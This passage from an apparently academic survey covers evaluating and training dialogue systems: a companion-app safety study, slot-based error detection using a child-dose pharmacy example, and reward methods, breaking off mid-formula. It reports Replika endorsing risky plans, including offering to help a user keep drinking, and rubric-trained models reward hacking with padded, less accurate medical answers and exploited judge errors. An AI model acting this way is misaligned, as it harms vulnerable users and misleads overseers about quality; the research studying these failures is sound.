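The effect of a reply also depends on what it responds to. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested this on Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner. They had a language model play nine vulnerable users in 25 risky scenarios, which produced 1,674 exchanges. GPT-5 then labelled each user message by type and gave each Replika reply two separate labels, one for its stance and one for whether it was harmful. The stances, which are broader categories than dialogue acts, were supporting or mirroring the user, replying neutrally, redirecting, and setting a boundary.

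Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of its replies. After a user stated a plan to do something risky, 71.8% of these supportive replies were harmful. The rate was 22.2% after users disclosed risky behaviour, 13.8% after they expressed a harmful belief, and much lower after constructive messages. Replika harmlessly praised one simulated user who talked about encouraging his daughter to build things, but it also offered to help another keep drinking every night to cope with flashbacks.

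A rater who rewarded warmth regardless of context would credit both replies. Separate labels for stance and harm let a developer see that supportive replies are a problem mainly after certain kinds of message. The developer can then train the companion to redirect the user in those cases without making it less warm in others.

Redirection and boundary-setting were almost never harmful, but Replika used them in only 79 replies, so there is little evidence about how well they work. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so the overall 15.2% rate of harmful replies doesn't estimate how often real users receive them. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' for 84% of stances in a sample of 100 exchanges and 86.8% of harm labels in a sample of 250.

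The link between context and harm follows partly from the definition of harm, because the researchers judged each reply in relation to the message before it. But the pattern also appeared in a second app, Character.ai, where 60.3% of supportive replies to risky plans were harmful.

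## Using slots to find omitted and wrong details

Unlike dialogue-act labels, slots hold values, so an analyst can use them to detect errors such as a wrong dose. An analyst who knows which details a conversation contains and which ones the system used can compare the two lists to find omissions.

### Marking each detail

The comparison has three steps:

1. List the slots that the user has filled or that the task needs.
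2. List the slots and values that the system used.
3. Mark each one as correct, wrong, omitted or added.

Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, use these four marks to check whether a text matches a set of facts. In their example, the data say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, but the text says Krakow (wrong). The text also leaves out the year she died (omitted) and mentions a husband who isn't in the data (added). They turn the marks into two scores:

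precision = correct / (correct + wrong + added)

recall = correct / (correct + wrong + omitted)

A wrong value lowers both scores, an addition lowers only precision, and an omission lowers only recall.

Suppose that a few turns later in the pharmacy conversation, the parent has said when the child had the last dose and that the child took a cold remedy with the same ingredient at lunch. The assistant then gives a dose "for a three-year-old".

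| Slot | In the conversation | Used in the reply | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's weight band | 12–15 kg | 12–15 kg | Correct |
| Product strength | Infant | Infant | Correct |
| Hours since last dose | More than 6 | More than 6 | Correct |
| Another medicine with the same ingredient | Yes | Not used | Omitted |
| Child's age | Not given | 3 years | Added |

Precision and recall are both 75%. The reply gets three of the four necessary slots right, but the one it misses could lead to an overdose.

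Added details are the hardest to detect automatically. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created errors in matched pairs of data and text, then measured how well language models found them. With only a prompt, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 82 out of 100 for omitted facts, 78 for wrong ones and 18 for added ones. The best of the smaller models the researchers trained for the task scored above 97 on omitted and wrong facts, but only 82 on added ones. A checker can look up each listed fact in the text, but this won't find an added fact because it isn't in the list. GPT-5.1 may also have scored lower on additions because it described them in different words from the dataset.

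### Joint goal accuracy and slot match rate

Dialogue researchers have two common ways to combine slot results into a score. Joint goal accuracy is the strict one:

joint goal accuracy = turns where every slot and value is right / all turns.

A single wrong, missing or extra slot makes the whole turn count as a failure. Slot match rate gives partial credit:

slot match rate = required slots conveyed / all required slots.

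The pharmacy reply has a slot match rate of 75% and fails on joint accuracy.

Slot-level scores can be much higher than joint goal accuracy. Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Mistakes*, trained a Llama model to track the dialogue state in MultiWOZ's booking conversations. Its F1 score for individual slots was 95.2, but its joint goal accuracy was only 64.3%. Small errors adding up would produce roughly this gap. If a system gets each of eight slots right 95% of the time, independently, it gets all eight right 66% of the time.

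Joint goal accuracy is strict about the slots it covers, but it usually measures only whether the system correctly recorded what the user has said so far. Before replies A and B, the parent had given the child's weight and the product's strength. A system that recorded both would get full marks for that turn, even if it sent reply B without asking about other medicines. It would also get full marks if it later recorded the cold remedy but ignored it when calculating the dose.

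To catch the first problem, an analyst needs a list of what the task requires. Reply B uses both slots the parent had filled, so it scores 100% against what the parent said, but it scores only 50% against the four slots needed for a safe dose. The recorded state is correct, so the analyst also needs to check the reply itself to find the second problem.

### Why equal weights are a coarse measure

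Another reply might take the cold remedy into account but use the weight band below the right one, making the dose slightly too low. Like the reply that risks an overdose, it gets three of four slots right, so its slot match rate is 75% and it fails on joint accuracy.

Equal weights therefore repeat the problem with coarse labels on a smaller scale, because averaging the marks hides which slot was wrong. Weighting slots by their information content would be worse. The other medicine accounts for only 1 of the 8 bits in the four slots, so the dangerous reply would score 7 out of 8.

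Developers could instead set the weights by potential harm. If the other-medicine slot were worth 7 points and each remaining slot 1, the dangerous reply would score 30% and the low-dose reply 90%. But no fixed weight is right for every conversation, because the harm of ignoring a slot depends on its value: ignoring this one is harmless if the child has taken nothing else. For a detail like this, a firm rule seems better than an average: the assistant shouldn't give a dose until it knows about any other medicines and has taken them into account.

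### Asking the user about doubtful slots

A system usually has no correct list to compare with during a live conversation, so it has to estimate where it may have gone wrong. Dey and colleagues do this with accountability modelling, which adds a small classifier to a language model that writes out the dialogue state. For each of the 30 slots in MultiWOZ, the classifier estimates the probability that the slot belongs in the state.

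The system compares these probabilities with the written state. It flags a slot as a probable addition if the state contains it but its probability is below 0.1, and as a probable omission if the state lacks it but its probability is at least 0.5. In one example, a user wants a park in the centre of town, but the model records only "park". The classifier gives the area slot a probability of 0.81, so the system can fill in "centre" or ask the user to confirm it.

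The table gives the results for Llama.

| Version | Joint goal accuracy | Turns with an omitted slot | Turns with an added slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.3% | 23.7% | 12.2% |
| With the classifier | 67.1% | 18.3% | 13.2% |
| Correcting its own errors | 70.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Asking the user to confirm | 70.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

The classifier helped even before the system corrected anything, probably because learning which slots matter also helps the model write the state. Most of the improvement came from fewer omissions.

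Asking the user improved accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over self-correction, and by less than half a point with the other two models tested. But GPT-4o mini played the user, reading the conversation and agreeing or disagreeing with each proposed value. It had no information beyond the transcript, so the test measured the benefit of a second reading. Dey and colleagues expect real users to do better because a real parent knows what they meant. Someone who trusts the assistant too much might still tap "yes" without reading the question, and this overreliance is what the researchers want to prevent.

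Confirmation can also prevent self-correction from spoiling a state that was right, an advantage the accuracy figures don't show. In one conversation, the assistant had mentioned a train from Cambridge and the user asked for a later one. The system wrongly added Cambridge as a departure point specified by the user. If it had asked instead, the user would only have had to answer one unnecessary question. A pharmacy could therefore ask about slots with probabilities much lower than 0.5, since an extra question does less harm than an overdose. The researchers chose their thresholds to maximise joint goal accuracy, which counts both kinds of mistake equally.

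The method wouldn't have stopped reply B, though. The classifier learns which slots have already come up in the conversation, and the parent hadn't mentioned another medicine, so a low probability for that slot would be correct and the system would flag nothing. The classifier also doesn't check values, so it could give the "hours since last dose" slot a high probability even when the number in it was wrong.

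### Omitted constraints and omitted requests

Omissions also differ in the purpose of the missing slot. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026), in *SpokenUS*, separate constraints, which are conditions the result must meet, from requests, which are things the user wants to find out. If someone asks for the phone number of an expensive Indian restaurant in the west of the city, the price, food and area are constraints and the phone number is a request.

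SpokenUS is a program that plays the user in spoken conversations, so that developers can test voice assistants without recruiting callers. Each simulated caller gets a goal and has to convey all of it. Across 100 goals, SpokenUS had a slot match rate of 99%, but it conveyed the whole goal in only 82 conversations. Of the 22 omissions, 18 were requests and 4 were constraints. It missed most of those requests after the conversation had moved to a second topic, such as from a restaurant to a taxi. With so few omissions, the split between requests and constraints could easily be different in another sample.

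The simulated caller makes these omissions, but the distinction is also useful for assistants, because a single count of omissions would combine two different errors. If an assistant gives the right dose but doesn't answer "and can she have it with milk?", the reply is incomplete, and the parent will probably notice and ask again. If it ignores the child's weight, the answer is wrong, but the parent is much less likely to notice because the reply looks finished.

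Lee and colleagues also found a problem that an analyst would miss by checking only against the system's own records. They tested GPT-4.1-mini as the assistant in conversations where SpokenUS had conveyed its whole goal. The assistant's slot F1 was 73.8 when it read the caller's exact words, and about 49.5 when it read a speech-recognition transcript. Assistants tended to accept misheard values without asking for confirmation, especially when the caller had hesitated or corrected themselves. If the software transcribes "two hours" as "ten hours" and the analyst extracts slots from the same transcript, the wrong value will be marked correct. To catch the error, the analyst needs the recording or the caller's own account.

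### Where a model loses a detail

When a detail is missing, the slot marks don't show where the model lost it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) investigates this in language models that search a database for the user, writing each query directly from the conversation without keeping a table of slots. It applies two tests to each constraint that the user stated but the query left out.

The first test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Just before the model wrote its query, the probe estimated whether the missing slot was active. For the second test, the researchers gave the model the slot's name and measured whether it assigned a higher probability to the right value or to a competing one. Together, the tests sort the omissions into three kinds, plus a remainder:

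- **Not represented:** the probe finds no sign of the slot.
- **Wrong value:** the slot is active, but the model favours a competing value.
- **Represented but unused:** the slot is active and no competing value is ahead, yet the query leaves it out.

In the pharmacy example, a model might fail to identify the last dose as relevant, favour "noon" after the parent has corrected this to three o'clock, or leave out the right time even though it is available.

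Dokme and Heck then tried a simple repair. They added only the name of the missing slot to the model's original query and let the model fill in the value.

| Kind of omission | Qwen-7B: cases | Qwen-7B: repaired | Llama-8B: cases | Llama-8B: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not represented | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Wrong value | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Represented but unused | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
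| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

The order is the same in both models, but the repair is far less effective in Llama. The figures for wrong values come from few cases, with 5 repairs out of 38 in Qwen and 1 out of 28 in Llama.

The sorting explains part of the contrast. The second test already measures which value the model favours once it has the slot's name, so we'd expect giving the model the name to repair cases that pass this test and not those that fail it. The researchers applied only the first test to the "not represented" group, so it probably includes some cases where the model would also have chosen the wrong value. Dokme and Heck therefore say that the categories predict which repairs work, but don't claim that they correspond to separate mechanisms.

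The label "not represented" also depends on what the probe can detect. Nearly half of the omissions with this label in Qwen disappeared once the model had the slot's name, so the model could still find those values. In other measurements from the paper, a probe could identify a value with 96–99% accuracy from the model's activity at the words where the user had stated it, but with only 18–31% accuracy just before the query. The models seem to leave most values where the user mentioned them and look them up when needed.

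This has a drawback when users change their minds, because the old value remains available. For queries that contained an outdated value, Dokme and Heck blocked the model from attending to the place where the user had first stated it. That repaired 17 of 28 errors in Qwen and 47 of 121 in Llama. A reminder that lists the necessary slots may help with details the model has but doesn't use, but when a user corrects a dose time, the model needs something that identifies the latest value.

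The researchers built a controller that uses the probe to decide which slots belong in the query, takes their values from the user's own words, and otherwise leaves the query unchanged. Averaged over five models, the controller raised the share of fully correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1% and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%. Even when the researchers built the queries from the correct slots and values, task success reached only 42.3%. Most of the remaining failures therefore had other causes, such as what the system did with the search results, so a high slot score is weak evidence that the user got what they needed.

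### Checking a conversation for contradictions

Slots also make it possible to check a whole conversation at once. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats a task-oriented dialogue as a constraint-satisfaction problem, in which every value has to fit with the others. The approach comes from a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*.

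In the 2026 paper's main example, a database lists two Spanish restaurants and a Lebanese one called Beirut. A user asks for Spanish food. The system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants, which contradicts the database, and later recommends Beirut. That recommendation is consistent with the database but contradicts the user's request, so a checker that looked at that reply alone would find nothing wrong.

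The method turns each value or count in the conversation into a variable and applies six kinds of rule:

- A value must be of the right type, so "north" can't be a kind of food.
- Mentions of the same detail must agree across turns.
- Alternatives listed in one sentence must differ.
- If the system says that nothing matches, the database must contain no match.
- If it says that something matches, there must be at least one.
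- If it gives a number, the count must be exact.

A program called a solver then finds every combination of values that satisfies the rules. If the conversation doesn't match any of them, the closest combination shows the smallest set of changes that would fix it. Here, "three" becomes "two", "Lebanese" becomes "Spanish" and "Beirut" becomes "Taberna", one of the Spanish restaurants.

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 MultiWOZ conversations, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random. Using the dataset's own slot annotations, it classified 91.6% correctly when it checked whole conversations and 79.0% when it checked each turn separately. When GPT-4o extracted the slots instead, accuracy for whole conversations fell to 75.9%, so extracting slots from ordinary language caused more errors than the logic did.

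Even the 91.6% is probably optimistic for real conversations. The researchers used the solver to help find and remove faulty conversations from the consistent half, and they made the inconsistent half by breaking the kinds of rules the solver checks. They acknowledge that naturally occurring errors may be harder.

The same rules can test language models. The researchers blanked out the values in 950 conversations and had models fill them in from the database. GPT-4o and o1 produced a fully consistent conversation only 14% of the time. Leaving out the rule about exact counts raised the share of consistent conversations to 21%, so miscounting was a common reason for failure. For a user, a wrong count is usually less serious than a recommendation for the wrong restaurant, but either error makes the whole conversation count as inconsistent.

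Reply B would pass these checks because its dose fits the child's weight and the product's strength, and no statement in the conversation contradicts it. The method creates variables from values that someone mentions, so it creates none for a question that nobody asks. To catch the omission, a developer would have to add a seventh kind of rule, which forbids a dose until certain slots have values.

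### Slots in open conversation

Most of this evidence comes from dialogues about restaurants, hotels and trains, where a database determines which details matter. Conversations about a bereavement or a difficult colleague have no predefined set of details. In *IntentionFrame*, Liang, Vo and Liao (2025) argue that fixed slots are too brittle for open conversation, while free summaries lack focus and consistency. In one of their examples, a user who is stressed at work starts talking about the singer Jacky Cheung. A conventional frame records the action "chat about stars" and the topic "Jacky Cheung", but omits the stress and the user's admiration for the singer.

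In the conference talk *The Conversation Inside the Model*, Heck (2026) says that developers have to rebuild slots for every new domain, whereas dialogue acts such as checking or acknowledging carry over. In his example from the map-reading task, a person in the 1991 recordings who was told to walk to the Roman baths replied that they had none on their map. A speech model given the same instruction said "Uh-huh". That reply lacks a question and contains no value to mark as wrong.

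But some newer systems still use slots. Heck describes function calling, in which a language model operates other software by filling in named fields, as slots "reborn". An assistant that books a flight or orders a prescription still has to put the right date or drug strength in the right field. Slots suit these actions, even when they don't suit the rest of the conversation.

IntentionFrame, a compromise between slots and free summaries, has four fixed headings with free text under each: the user's situation, their emotion, the action they want to take, and the knowledge that has come up. In the pharmacy example, the entries might be a child with a fever at home, worry, giving another dose, and the name of the syrup. Human raters scored a sample of such descriptions at about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance, detail and accuracy.

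Liang and colleagues then gave the descriptions to ChatGPT while it talked to users in a recommendation task. ChatGPT's success rate rose from 79.5% to 85.4%, compared with 81.2% for the best earlier method they tested. In emotional-support conversations, leaving out the emotion heading caused the largest drop, from 84.5% to 76.9%, while in recommendation the largest drop came from leaving out the action heading. These results suggest that the most useful details depend on the kind of conversation, so a single set of slots would work badly for some conversations.

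These results don't show that free text is better than slots, because none of the comparison systems received the same information in slot form. Success in the recommendation task also meant the assistant had steered the user to a chosen target, which isn't the same as understanding what the user wanted. Free text is harder to check than slots. An analyst can see at once that "6 hours" and "2 hours" differ, but has to judge whether "worried about the fever" and "anxious parent" mean the same thing.

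Four broad headings are still a schema. A cold remedy fits under them if the parent mentions it, but they don't prompt anyone to ask about one. The pharmacy's slots include that question because a designer thought of it, but they omit liver disease, which can also affect whether a medicine is safe. A reply that ignored a parent's remark about the child's liver would still score four out of four.

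Developers can lose details even when they start with a good schema. Labruna and colleagues used two prompts to extract slots with GPT-4o. The first covered area, food, price, departure and destination, but the second limited the output to area, food and price. The solver would therefore miss any error about where a train leaves from. Dey and colleagues similarly note that their classifier can't handle a new slot without new annotated data.

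A schema can therefore detect only losses in the slots its designers included. Developers can reduce the problem by asking a language model to report any facts in the conversation that fit no slot, and having a pharmacist review them. But this resembles the search for added facts, where GPT-5.1 did poorly, and it would still miss anything that neither the parent nor the assistant had mentioned. Someone who knows the subject has to add slots for those facts.

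## Turning one overall rating into more detailed training signals

Slots and dialogue acts can show what a reply left out, but a model learns from them only if developers turn them into a training signal. The overall rating cannot show what is missing, because processing a rating cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so each method below gets that information from another source.

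| Method | Where the extra detail comes from |
|---|---|
| Dividing a rating among turns | The transcript and a language model's prior knowledge |
| Rewarding progress on a task | Annotated lists of slots |
| Pairing replies with different dialogue acts | Act labels, known answers and a simulated user |
| Comparing short segments | A language model's opinion of where a conversation went wrong |
| Commenting on each step | A second model, trained on problems with known answers |
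| Scoring against a rubric | The people or models who write the criteria |

### Dividing a rating among turns

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) starts with one score for a whole conversation. Its data come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls that last about half an hour each. After a call, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt. The method, LLM-GELI, has three stages:

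1. A frozen language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads the transcript and one participant's rating. It divides the rating among the other speaker's utterances, giving each a positive, negative or zero share. The prompt requires the shares to add up to the rating.
2. The researchers train a small reward model to predict these shares from the text.
3. They fine-tune Llama 2 with PPO, using the reward model's scores.

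In a second version, o3-mini also receives descriptions of the listener's voice, gaze and facial expressions.

The rating hardly constrains the shares. If a rating of 6 is divided among three utterances, the shares could be (2, 2, 2), (6, 0, 0) or (−3, 4, 5). An average call has 159 turns, so the only constraint on about 80 shares is their sum. The choice of split depends on o3-mini's reading of the transcript and its general knowledge of conversation, which may be wrong. The researchers warn that o3-mini may misjudge unfamiliar settings, and that small changes to the prompt can change the shares considerably.

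The baselines for LLM-GELI included RRD, which estimates the shares statistically from the ratings, and GELI, which combines RRD with a hand-designed rule for interpreting facial expressions. Others used only facial expressions or the sentiment of the text. Crowd workers read replies from each model and chose the best on nine criteria, including which model they would want to talk to again. The table gives the percentage who chose each model on that criterion.

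| Model | Video calls | Synthetic chats (SODA) | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before this training | 16.3 | 5.3 | 17.1 |
| RRD | 2.3 | 1.3 | 12.0 |
| GELI | 23.3 | 6.3 | 31.1 |
| LLM-GELI, text only | 20.0 | 3.7 | 31.1 |
| LLM-GELI with nonverbal cues | 21.3 | 6.3 | 39.9 |

LLM-GELI did about as well as GELI and saves developers the work of designing a rule by hand. But the text-only version did not improve results on SODA, and the researchers trained each model only once. In emotional support, the models' replies also became less sensible as they became more appealing. Workers judged 92% of Llama 2's original replies sensible, compared with 83% for text-only LLM-GELI and 77% for the version with nonverbal cues.

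There is also little evidence that the text-only shares go to the right turns. Their sum matched the rating much more closely than the sum of the baselines' shares did, but many wrong divisions would also add up to the rating. The reward model trained on the text-only shares gave almost identical average scores to utterances that drew a positive facial expression and those that didn't (a difference of −0.001). With nonverbal cues, the difference was 0.012 in the expected direction. In one call, a speaker asked whether the listener had finished college. The text-only version scored the question as neutral or mildly positive, while the version with cues gave it a negative share, probably because the listener looked uncomfortable.

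Even a correct division of the rating can still reproduce the rater's mistake. If the parent in the pharmacy example gave the conversation 9 out of 10 for a quick, friendly answer, most of the credit should go to reply B. The prompt instructs o3-mini to explain the rating, so the model has no basis for deducting points for a missing question about other medicines, even if it can identify the question as important.

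Other methods get turn-level rewards without dividing an overall rating. *EIBench* (2026) bases rewards on changes in a simulated user's state after each turn. *MICA* (2026) combines each turn's immediate reward with rewards from later in the dialogue. These methods avoid the rater's mistakes but depend on the realism of the simulated user or other source of turn-level rewards.

### Rewarding progress on a task

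In task-oriented dialogue, developers can compare a system's output with annotated slots. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, used this comparison to reward a model as it wrote the dialogue state, its next act and its reply. An "understanding" reward measures how many of the user's constraints the model has recorded, and a "generation" reward measures how many of the requested details it has included. Both have the form

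reward = (correct / required) × exp(−α × missing / required),

where α sets the penalty for missing values. If α is 1 and the model has three of four required values, the reward is 0.75 × 0.78, or about 0.58. It rises to 1 when the fourth value appears.

On MultiWOZ, a model trained only to imitate examples offered a suitable restaurant, hotel or other result in 86.0% of dialogues and supplied all the requested details in 81.8%. Adding both rewards raised these figures to 96.1% and 92.4%. Each reward alone gave about half the improvement.

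The method needs slot annotations, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to extend to open conversation. The formula penalises missing values but not added ones, so a model could exploit it by recording ten values to improve its chance of including the four correct ones.

The reward doesn't measure clarity or tone, so optimizing slot counts could make the conversation worse. A pharmacy assistant might repeat every detail the parent had given and make the dose hard to find. The experiments show little sign of this. The model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with human replies, was 17.2 both before and after reinforcement learning. The best rival model scored 20.5, but it was trained on more dialogue data. On a different dataset, human raters found the model's replies as fluent as those of the stronger of two rival models.

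The reward treats each turn as a separate episode and counts only details that the user has supplied or requested, which is a more serious problem for the pharmacy. The system would get no reward for asking about other medicines, even if the answer prevented an overdose in the next turn.

Later work combines rewards over different time spans. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) rewards positive emotion at each turn and task success over the whole dialogue. For sales agents, *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) combines rules about repetition, length and style at each turn with a reward for the whole session. Developers then have to decide how much weight to give a pleasant turn relative to a completed task, and a poor choice could bring back the preference for warmth over safety.

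### Pairing replies that differ in dialogue act

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun et al., 2025) keeps the ordinary preference label but controls what each pair compares. Its method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), starts with conversations in which the assistant either answers or asks for clarification. The actual reply is preferred, and a language model writes a rejected reply that takes the other action.

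During training, the model being trained writes its own reply to the same message, and a classifier identifies the act. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the act is wrong, the new reply replaces the rejected one.
- If the act is right, a simulated user answers any clarifying questions until the model gives a final answer. A correct answer makes the whole exchange the new preferred example, and an incorrect one makes it the new rejected example.

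The model then learns from the updated pair through DPO. Both columns of the table give F1 scores on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial tables and text, after training on 50 conversations.

| Training | Choosing the right act | Answering after a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 |
| ACT with randomly chosen acts | 63.2 | 32.8 |
| ACT without simulated conversations | 81.4 | 50.1 |
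| Full ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 |

The contrast between acts matters a great deal. With random acts, the model did worse than with plain imitation. Simulating the rest of the conversation had little effect on when the model asked questions, but it improved how the model used the answers.

ACT's benefit shrinks as the amount of training data grows. On a task that involved writing database queries, ACT roughly doubled the share of correct results from 21.9% to 43.6% with 50 conversations, but raised it only from 51.0% to 52.3% with 250. Training by imitation on all 14,000 available examples reached 63.1%. On a reading-comprehension task, ACT gave better final answers than imitation but was slightly worse at choosing the dialogue act with 100 or 250 conversations.

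Act labels are easy to produce. When Chen and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the acts, its labels matched the existing ones 98.5% of the time, and training on them worked almost as well as training on the existing labels. But ACT also needs a simulated user and a correct final answer for each conversation, and few open-ended conversations have a correct answer.

ACT's two acts, clarifying and answering, are also coarse. A question about the child's favourite flavour and one about other medicines would both count as clarification. ACT could distinguish them only by the dose the assistant eventually gave, and only if the simulated parent knew about the cold remedy. A warning or referral would count as an answer unless developers added more acts.

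### Comparing short segments

Training on a preference between two whole conversations penalises every turn of the worse one, including the good turns. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong et al., 2025) compares short segments instead. It uses SOTOPIA, a simulation in which two characters with private goals negotiate, cooperate or compete. GPT-4o scores each conversation from 0 to 10 on how well a character achieved its goal and from −5 to 5 on the characters' relationship.

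If the goal score is below 7, GPT-4o picks a turn where the model went wrong. The model generates five new continuations from that point, and the researchers keep the best one if it is better than the original. GPT-4o then selects the part of the new version that made it better. The researchers pair this segment with one of the same length from the original and apply DPO to the turns in both.

The preferred and rejected segments need the same number of turns so that an unknown constant, Z, cancels out in the derivation. Each turn's reward equals a term that developers can compute plus β log Z, where β is a fixed training setting. Subtracting one segment's total reward from the other's removes Z only if both segments have the same number of β log Z terms, one per turn. Training collapsed when the rejected segment had three turns and the preferred one had one.

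The table gives scores for a Llama 8B model talking to a copy of itself.

| Unit of comparison | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 7.81 | 3.05 |
| One turn | 7.95 | 3.28 |
| Whole conversation | 8.29 | 3.39 |
| Every turn from the error onwards | 8.19 | 3.34 |
| Three-turn segment | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| Segment chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 3.69 |

Using three turns instead of one produced most of the gain, and letting GPT-4o choose the length added a little more. With GPT-4o as the other speaker, the advantage over whole conversations was only 0.11 points for goals (8.13 against 8.02). The results come from a single test run, so that difference isn't strong evidence.

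GPT-4o can introduce a new error by blaming the wrong turn. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and, on average, judged its choice of turn correct in 68%, ambiguous in 27% and wrong in 5%. Keeping the segments equal in length can also bring harmless turns into the rejected segment or leave out some of the mistakes. Since GPT-4o both locates the errors and scores the results, a problem it misses will probably affect both steps. In the pharmacy conversation, it would have to identify a friendly reply with a plausible dose as the error.

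### Commenting on each step

A score for every turn still doesn't show what to change. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRIDE* that a scalar reward can give the same value to quite different errors, so they use written comments instead. They built STRIDE for mathematics and other reasoning tasks and did not test it on dialogue.

STRIDE trains two models together. A generator solves problems step by step, and a verifier comments on each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. When the generator fails and the verifier finds an error, the generator tries again from each step up to the first mistake, with the verifier's comments in its prompt. The comments change what the generator tries, but the reward is still coarse because it depends only on whether the new final answer is correct.

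A Qwen 7B model trained using only final answers averaged 37.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 46.1% with TANGO, an earlier method that converts a verifier's comments into scores, and 51.1% with STRIDE. A Llama 8B model averaged 32.3%, 33.5% and 36.0% with the same three methods. Some of the benchmarks are very small. On AIME 2024, for example, which has 30 problems, the Qwen model solved two more with STRIDE than with TANGO.

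An experiment on another benchmark, MATH-500, separates the effect of the comments from that of the extra attempts. Ordinary training reached 74.6%, restarting from several steps without comments reached 79.1%, and adding comments reached 84.6%. So nearly half the improvement came from restarting at several steps. Adding scores for individual steps lowered the result to 82.6%.

The drawback is that this method needs a second model, the verifier, which learns to find errors only during training. GPT-5 judged that the verifier located errors correctly only 8% of the time at first and 68% later. This is tolerable in mathematics, because a bad comment that leads to a wrong answer earns no reward. Ordinary conversation lacks this check, so even when a comment helps the model find a better reply, training favours that reply only if the final judge rates it higher. For example, if the verifier told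 the pharmacy assistant to ask about other medicines but the final judge rated reply B higher, training would still favour B.

### Scoring against a rubric

Rubrics, which DiagSafe uses to evaluate safety, can also supply training rewards. A judge model checks a reply against each criterion, and the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is a criterion's weight and sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 otherwise. (Some versions also subtract points for unwanted content.) A pharmacist could write "asks about other medicines before giving a dose" as a criterion, so a rubric can cover an omission that raters overlook.

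But adding up criteria lets a model make up for missing the important one by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B this way on medical questions. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed rubrics from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether a reply gets the key decision right. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

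The problem was visible in the reward before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A reply earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group and avoids a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table compares ProRubric with other ways of using the rubric.

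| Training | Physicians' criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with replies 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score after reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

A single overall score did as well as ProRubric when the judge had read all the criteria first. This suggests that detailed criteria can help by guiding the judge, even if the judge reports only one number. Still, every reinforcement-learning method in the table lowered the model's score on the physicians' criteria well below its starting point. Imitating example replies from the same medical dataset raised that score to 66.3 and did slightly better than ProRubric on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. However, the imitation-trained model did worse on multiple-choice medical and science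 questions.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar reversal and suspected that gaps in the rubrics caused it. In the rubrics they studied, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding unwanted content. When three frontier models used the rubrics to compare replies to medical prompts, they preferred those of a model trained with a strong judge over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the replies more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The explanation about gaps is compatible with the one about sums, since a long list of things to include offers many easy points.

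The model can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About 36% of the wrong credits went to replies that met only part of a multi-part criterion. ProRubric's groups are criteria of this kind, so they may need an especially accurate judge.

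Several newer methods are designed to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable defects before training begins. None of these methods is guaranteed to add a check that the rubric's writers didn't know was necessary. The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used single replies, so they don't show whether training with a rubric can teach a model to ask questions before answering.

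### Measuring the information each turn adds

Developers can also score a conversation's turns without a rating or a rubric. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) estimates how much new, relevant information an assistant's answers add. The ideal measure would be how much the answers reduce uncertainty about what the user needs to know. Nobody can calculate that directly for open conversation, so the paper approximates it.

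A small language model converts each sentence of an answer into a vector, z, that represents its meaning. A matrix, J, keeps track of the meanings that earlier sentences have covered. A new sentence adds

gain = ½ log(1 + α zᵀJ⁻¹z),

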